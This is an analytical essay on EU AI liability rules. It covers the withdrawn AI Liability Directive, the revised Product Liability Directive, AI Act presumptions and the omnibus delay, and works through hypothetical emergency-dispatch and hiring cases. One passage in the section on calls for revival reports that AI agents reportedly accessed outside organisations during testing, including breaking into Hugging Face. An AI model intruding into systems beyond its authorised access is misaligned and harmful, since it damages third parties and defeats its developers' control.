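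Members of the Internal Market Committee called the directive unnecessary. They had a point about injuries from defective software, since the revised Product Liability Directive has its own presumptions for such cases. But that law does not help a rejected job applicant, or anyone whose complaint is about a careless deployer. Voss rejected the argument that the AI Act made the directive redundant. He told the IAPP that the Act is meant to prevent harm, while the directive would have applied after harm had occurred.

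The push for simplification explains the timing better. The Commission presented its work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had just promised at an AI summit in Paris to "cut red tape". Voss blamed industry lobbyists. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, welcomed the decision, and other trade groups had asked for it two weeks earlier. The industry wanted the withdrawal, but this does not show that its lobbying was decisive.

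The evidence for American pressure is weaker. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology rules at the same Paris summit, just before the withdrawal became public. Frattone thought US opposition may have influenced the Commission, but noted that the proposal's prospects were already poor. A work programme takes longer than a few days to prepare, so Vance's speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, although earlier pressure from Washington might have contributed. The most likely explanation is that weak support among governments made the directive easy to drop, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to drop it then.

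### The calls for revival

Incidents involving AI agents reopened the matter less than a year after the committee's vote against a lawsuit had seemed to end it. Jahangir reported in October 2026 that the Commission was looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly accessed outside organisations during testing. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then floated his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

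On 22 October, Parliament debated the global governance of AI, and much of the discussion concerned liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be liable for harm, as the maker of a phone charger is if it explodes. She accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please President Trump and asked for a law that also covered the testing and development of AI.

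The Commission sent Jozef Síkela, its commissioner for international partnerships, to defend the withdrawal. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, he said the Commission had supported the directive, but the Council was very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, went further, arguing that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that more regulation would leave European developers further behind their American and Chinese competitors.

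Kokalari's argument about competitiveness deserves an answer, but her argument about the rulebook is weak. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, pointed out that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, made a better argument against revival in 2025. He told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination can still sue under national law, and that the differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much. That may be true of discrimination or negligence law, but it does not help someone who cannot get the evidence to prove her case, which was the problem the directive was supposed to solve. Frattone concluded that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses, because companies would have needed experts in each country's law anyway.

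Supporters of revival also have a problem, because the 2022 draft does not fit the incidents that prompted their campaign. Suppose a company in Hugging Face's position sued an AI developer over a break-in. Unlike the revised Product Liability Directive, the draft would have allowed companies to claim. But it offered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and general-purpose AI did not automatically count as high-risk, which is why Hacker had wanted to add it. The company would have had to prove the developer's fault without a disclosure order under the directive, then convince the court that proving the link between that fault and the agent's behaviour was excessively difficult. Van Sparrentak's request for a new law covering testing therefore fits these incidents better than Agius Saliba's request for the old one.

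Children's use of chatbots has since raised the question of responsibility again. On 10 November, Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, published *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), about a seminar that it said had exposed gaps in EU laws protecting children online. Renew was among the groups in the Internal Market Committee that rejected the directive in February 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Supporters of a new law would probably need Renew's votes, but the seminar does not mean that the group has changed its mind.

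## How the liability rules depend on the AI Act

An injured person cannot claim compensation under the AI Act, but proof that a company broke the Act can help her win under another law. A breach could have triggered the presumption of causality in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, and it can trigger a presumption of defect under the revised Product Liability Directive. Covington explicitly described the link in the withdrawn proposal, but its main guides to the revised directive do not mention the one that is about to take effect.

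### Covington's account of the link

In their 2022 post, Cooper and his co-authors described the AI Liability Directive as a complement to the AI Act and linked both of the directive's presumptions to duties under the Act. They also listed "non-compliance with mandatory safety requirements" as one ground for presuming a defect under the product liability draft, but did not say that the AI Act would contain such requirements.

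Covington's 2024 alert also leaves out the AI Act. It cites NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, and the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products. The omission was understandable in March 2024, when the AI Act was not yet law, but it is harder to explain in the October update, two months after the Act entered into force. NIS2 is also an odd example, because it mainly regulates organisations that run important services, not products.

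In the August 2026 version of its transposition post on Inside Privacy, Covington gave three examples of presumptions but left out the one for breaches of safety rules. The firm may explain the link to clients directly, but a developer who relied on these guides might not notice that its AI Act records could become evidence against it in a product liability case.

Other firms that advise companies state the link more directly. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU product liability reform* warns technology companies that if a product breaches the AI Act's mandatory safety requirements, it is presumed defective. Bonneville's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists AI Act breaches among the triggers for the new presumptions.

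### Which breaches point to a defect

Those warnings are slightly too broad, because a breach of the AI Act counts only if the breached duty is a product safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

Lawyers disagree about how many of the AI Act's duties meet this test. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) separates duties that shape the product from duties about how the company works. The firm thinks a court can infer a defect from poor training data, inadequate information for users, or weak accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It doubts that a court can do the same from failures in risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment (the checks before sale) or monitoring after sale, since a company can neglect these and still produce a safe system. Later, however, the post gives a missing risk management system as an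 example of a breach that can trigger the presumption.

Reed Smith takes a broader view, under which gaps in the technical documentation could also be enough. Bird & Bird's *Liability of Healthcare AI Providers in the EU* goes further and argues that failure to meet any of the main high-risk duties can support a claim of defect. But that argument rests on Article 7(2)(f), which only requires courts to take safety requirements into account, so it does not show that every such failure leads to a presumption.

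Freshfields' distinction is useful, but it seems to put human oversight in the wrong category. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system that gives its user no way to override a dangerous output therefore breaks a rule about the product itself.

A purely formal breach of the AI Act will rarely be enough to create a presumption of defect. A developer that forgets to enter its system in the EU's public database breaks the Act, but the missing entry does not make the system more dangerous. Freshfields reaches the same conclusion in its chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), relying on recital 34 of the revised directive. Under that recital, a regulator's intervention does not create the presumption by itself either.

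A product that cannot log information breaches safety requirements where the law requires logging, as Article 12 of the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The recital that Reed Smith quotes covers products "not equipped with the means to log information", so a claimant cannot rely on it if the system kept logs that somebody later deleted.

The AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and retain the logs they control. If a hospital ignores these duties, that breach gives the court no reason to presume the product is defective, because it concerns only the hospital's conduct. Under Article 13 of the revised directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the damage remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else's mistake, such as the hospital's, also contributed.

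The victim usually has to sue the deployer under national law. Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* notes an exception for deployers that have become manufacturers by rebranding or substantially modifying the system.

### An emergency call rated too low

Suppose that in spring 2028 a man with chest pain calls an ambulance. The emergency service uses new AI software that ranks calls by urgency and sends ambulances in that order. It rates his call too low, the ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, and he survives with permanent heart damage. The AI Act classifies such software as high-risk, so it should record events automatically, but the developer never built in logging.

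Under the revised directive, the patient can sue the developer as the manufacturer. If he proves that the AI Act required the software to keep logs and that it cannot, the court presumes it is defective. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with test results, but it has no record of how the software handled the patient's call.

The patient still has to link the defect to his injury, and the missing logs help him less with this. The court presumes causation only if the damage is typical of the defect, and the developer will argue that a missing logging function does not delay ambulances. The patient's best response is to invoke the presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case, arguing that nobody can reconstruct the ranking without logs. He then has to show that the software probably misjudged his call and that the delay probably made his injury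 worse, using the recording of the call, the dispatch times and a cardiologist's opinion.

A breach of the training data requirements would help him more. He could ask the court to order disclosure of the developer's test reports and training data. If these showed that the software was trained on too few calls from people with his symptoms, the harm would be consistent with the defect, because the software would be likely to underrate such calls. The court could then presume causation without asking whether he faced excessive difficulties in proving it.

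Under the withdrawn proposal, the claimant would have had to show that someone was at fault, and the missing logs would have helped him less. Logging was not among the AI Act duties whose breach could lead to a presumption against a developer. The penalty for defying a disclosure order would not have helped him either, because it concerned evidence that the defendant had, and these logs never existed.

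The patient would therefore have needed another breach, such as poor accuracy or inadequate training data. He could then have asked the court to presume that this breach had led to the low rating. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission proposes reform on liability rules for artificial intelligence* (2022), the developer could have rebutted that presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. It could also have tried to avoid the presumption by arguing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence, but a developer whose product kept no logs would have struggled to make that argument. Even with the presumption, the patient would have had to prove that the low rating caused his heart damage.

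The proposal had the advantage of also covering claims against the emergency service. If the service had ignored the developer's instructions to check low-rated calls, for instance, the patient could have asked the court to presume that this failure influenced the output. But the proposal would not have helped him if a dispatcher had treated the rating as advice and made the decision personally.

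### The same breach in hiring software

Now suppose the software ranks job applicants and rejects a woman because of her ethnicity. The developer has the same duties about training data and logs, but even if she proved that it broke all of them, she could not claim for discrimination under the revised directive, because the directive excludes that kind of harm.

If rejection by biased hiring software led to diagnosed depression, a job applicant could try to claim for damage to her psychological health. The court would have to accept that the software is unsafe as well as unfair, which is far from certain.

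Under the withdrawn proposal, if a claimant proved that the software's training data was biased, the court could have presumed that the bias caused her low ranking. She now depends on equality law. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But she still has to find those facts, and the software's records may be the only source.

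### The AI omnibus and the missing year

Both examples assume that the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

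The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and emergency calls;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

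As a result, the revised Product Liability Directive starts to apply almost a year before the duties that would make it most useful in claims over high-risk AI. If the software was sold in January 2027 and the patient's accident happened that spring, the AI Act would not yet have required the developer to include logging. The court could not presume a defect from missing logs unless another law required them.

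The problem may persist after the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying.

The patient could still bring a claim in 2027. He could argue that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and point to the AI Act as evidence of what lawmakers thought a careful developer should do, though the court would not have to agree. He could also ask for disclosure and rely on the presumption that applies when a case is excessively difficult to prove, and the missing logs would help him show that his was. If the software counted as a medical device, a breach of the EU's medical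 device rules could also lead the court to presume a defect.

The delay would have weakened the withdrawn proposal more than the revised directive. The proposal's presumption of causality against developers of high-risk systems depended on AI Act duties, so without those duties a claimant would have had little to rely on. Only one of the revised directive's presumptions depends on other safety laws.

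The omnibus treats machinery, including the robot lawnmower, differently. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, and that the Commission can add AI safety requirements under that regulation instead. According to Freshfields' chapter for Chambers, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to log safety-relevant decisions. If the mower keeps learning in use, the neighbour with the injured foot might therefore be able to rely on missing logs more than ten months before the patient could.

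### The 2025 proposal for strict liability

A study published on 24 July 2025 proposed a rule under which the patient would not have to prove any breach. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, wrote the study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Covington repeatedly called the rule the Parliament's proposal in its Inside Privacy post, but the study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the Parliament's position.

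Bertolini starts from a problem that presumptions do not solve well. He imagines a man with AI-controlled prosthetic arms who drives off the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced the arms badly. Some of these causes could have combined, and others rule each other out. Making all the companies involved jointly liable does not help, because the claimant first has to show that each of them is liable.

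Bertolini proposes making one party pay first and letting it recover the money from others later. That party, the operator, controls the high-risk system and benefits from its use. Alternatively, the law could make the provider and the deployer, as defined in the AI Act, liable. Covington reported that liability would depend on the companies' "degree of involvement", which makes the idea sound more complicated than it is. In Bertolini's main explanation, the court would ask whose product or service the victim was using, or who was using the system professionally when the damage occurred. It would not have to measure each company's contribution.

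Covington's account of the remaining terms is accurate. The defendant could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken care or the system had acted autonomously. It could rely only on force majeure (an extraordinary event outside its control) and perhaps on the victim's own reckless behaviour. The table compares the proposal with both directives.

| Point | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Bertolini's proposal |
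|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturer, or sometimes another company in the supply chain | Whoever was at fault | Operator, or provider and deployer |
| What the claimant must establish besides damage | Defect and causation | Fault and causation | That a high-risk system caused the damage |
| Harm covered | Injury, property and private data | Any harm that national law compensates | Any harm, including damage to the system itself |
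| Failure that nobody could have foreseen | Defence, unless national law removes it | Usually no fault | No defence |

Bertolini would not cap compensation. The Parliament's 2020 proposal, on which he builds, limited it to €2 million for death or injury. He thinks that is too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car accident with several victims.

Bertolini considered the 2022 draft of the AI Liability Directive worse than having no directive, which Covington does not mention. He expected that national courts would avoid its complicated presumptions and that its existence would block a better law. His study therefore does not support reviving that draft. As a compromise, he would have accepted a special fault-based rule for high-risk systems.

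Bertolini's proposal still depends on the AI Act because it covers only high-risk systems, though claimants would not need to show a breach. He admits that the Act's categories are not based on measured danger, and that developers can sometimes decide for themselves that their system is not high-risk. Under a strict liability rule, that decision could determine whether a victim receives any compensation, so he wants an official procedure to certify it.

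The patient's claim would be much simpler than under either directive, because he could sue the emergency service without proving a defect or explaining the missing logs. The service could then try to recover the money from the developer. He would still need medical evidence that the delay worsened his injury, so Bertolini is too optimistic in expecting the rule to make litigation almost unnecessary. Bertolini also expects defendants to insure themselves and raise prices to cover the cost, but a tax-funded emergency service cannot easily pass on costs this way.

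The rejected applicant would gain even more, because the proposal covers every type of harm. She could claim compensation from the employer without proving that anyone was careless, as long as she could show that she didn't get the job because of the software's ranking.
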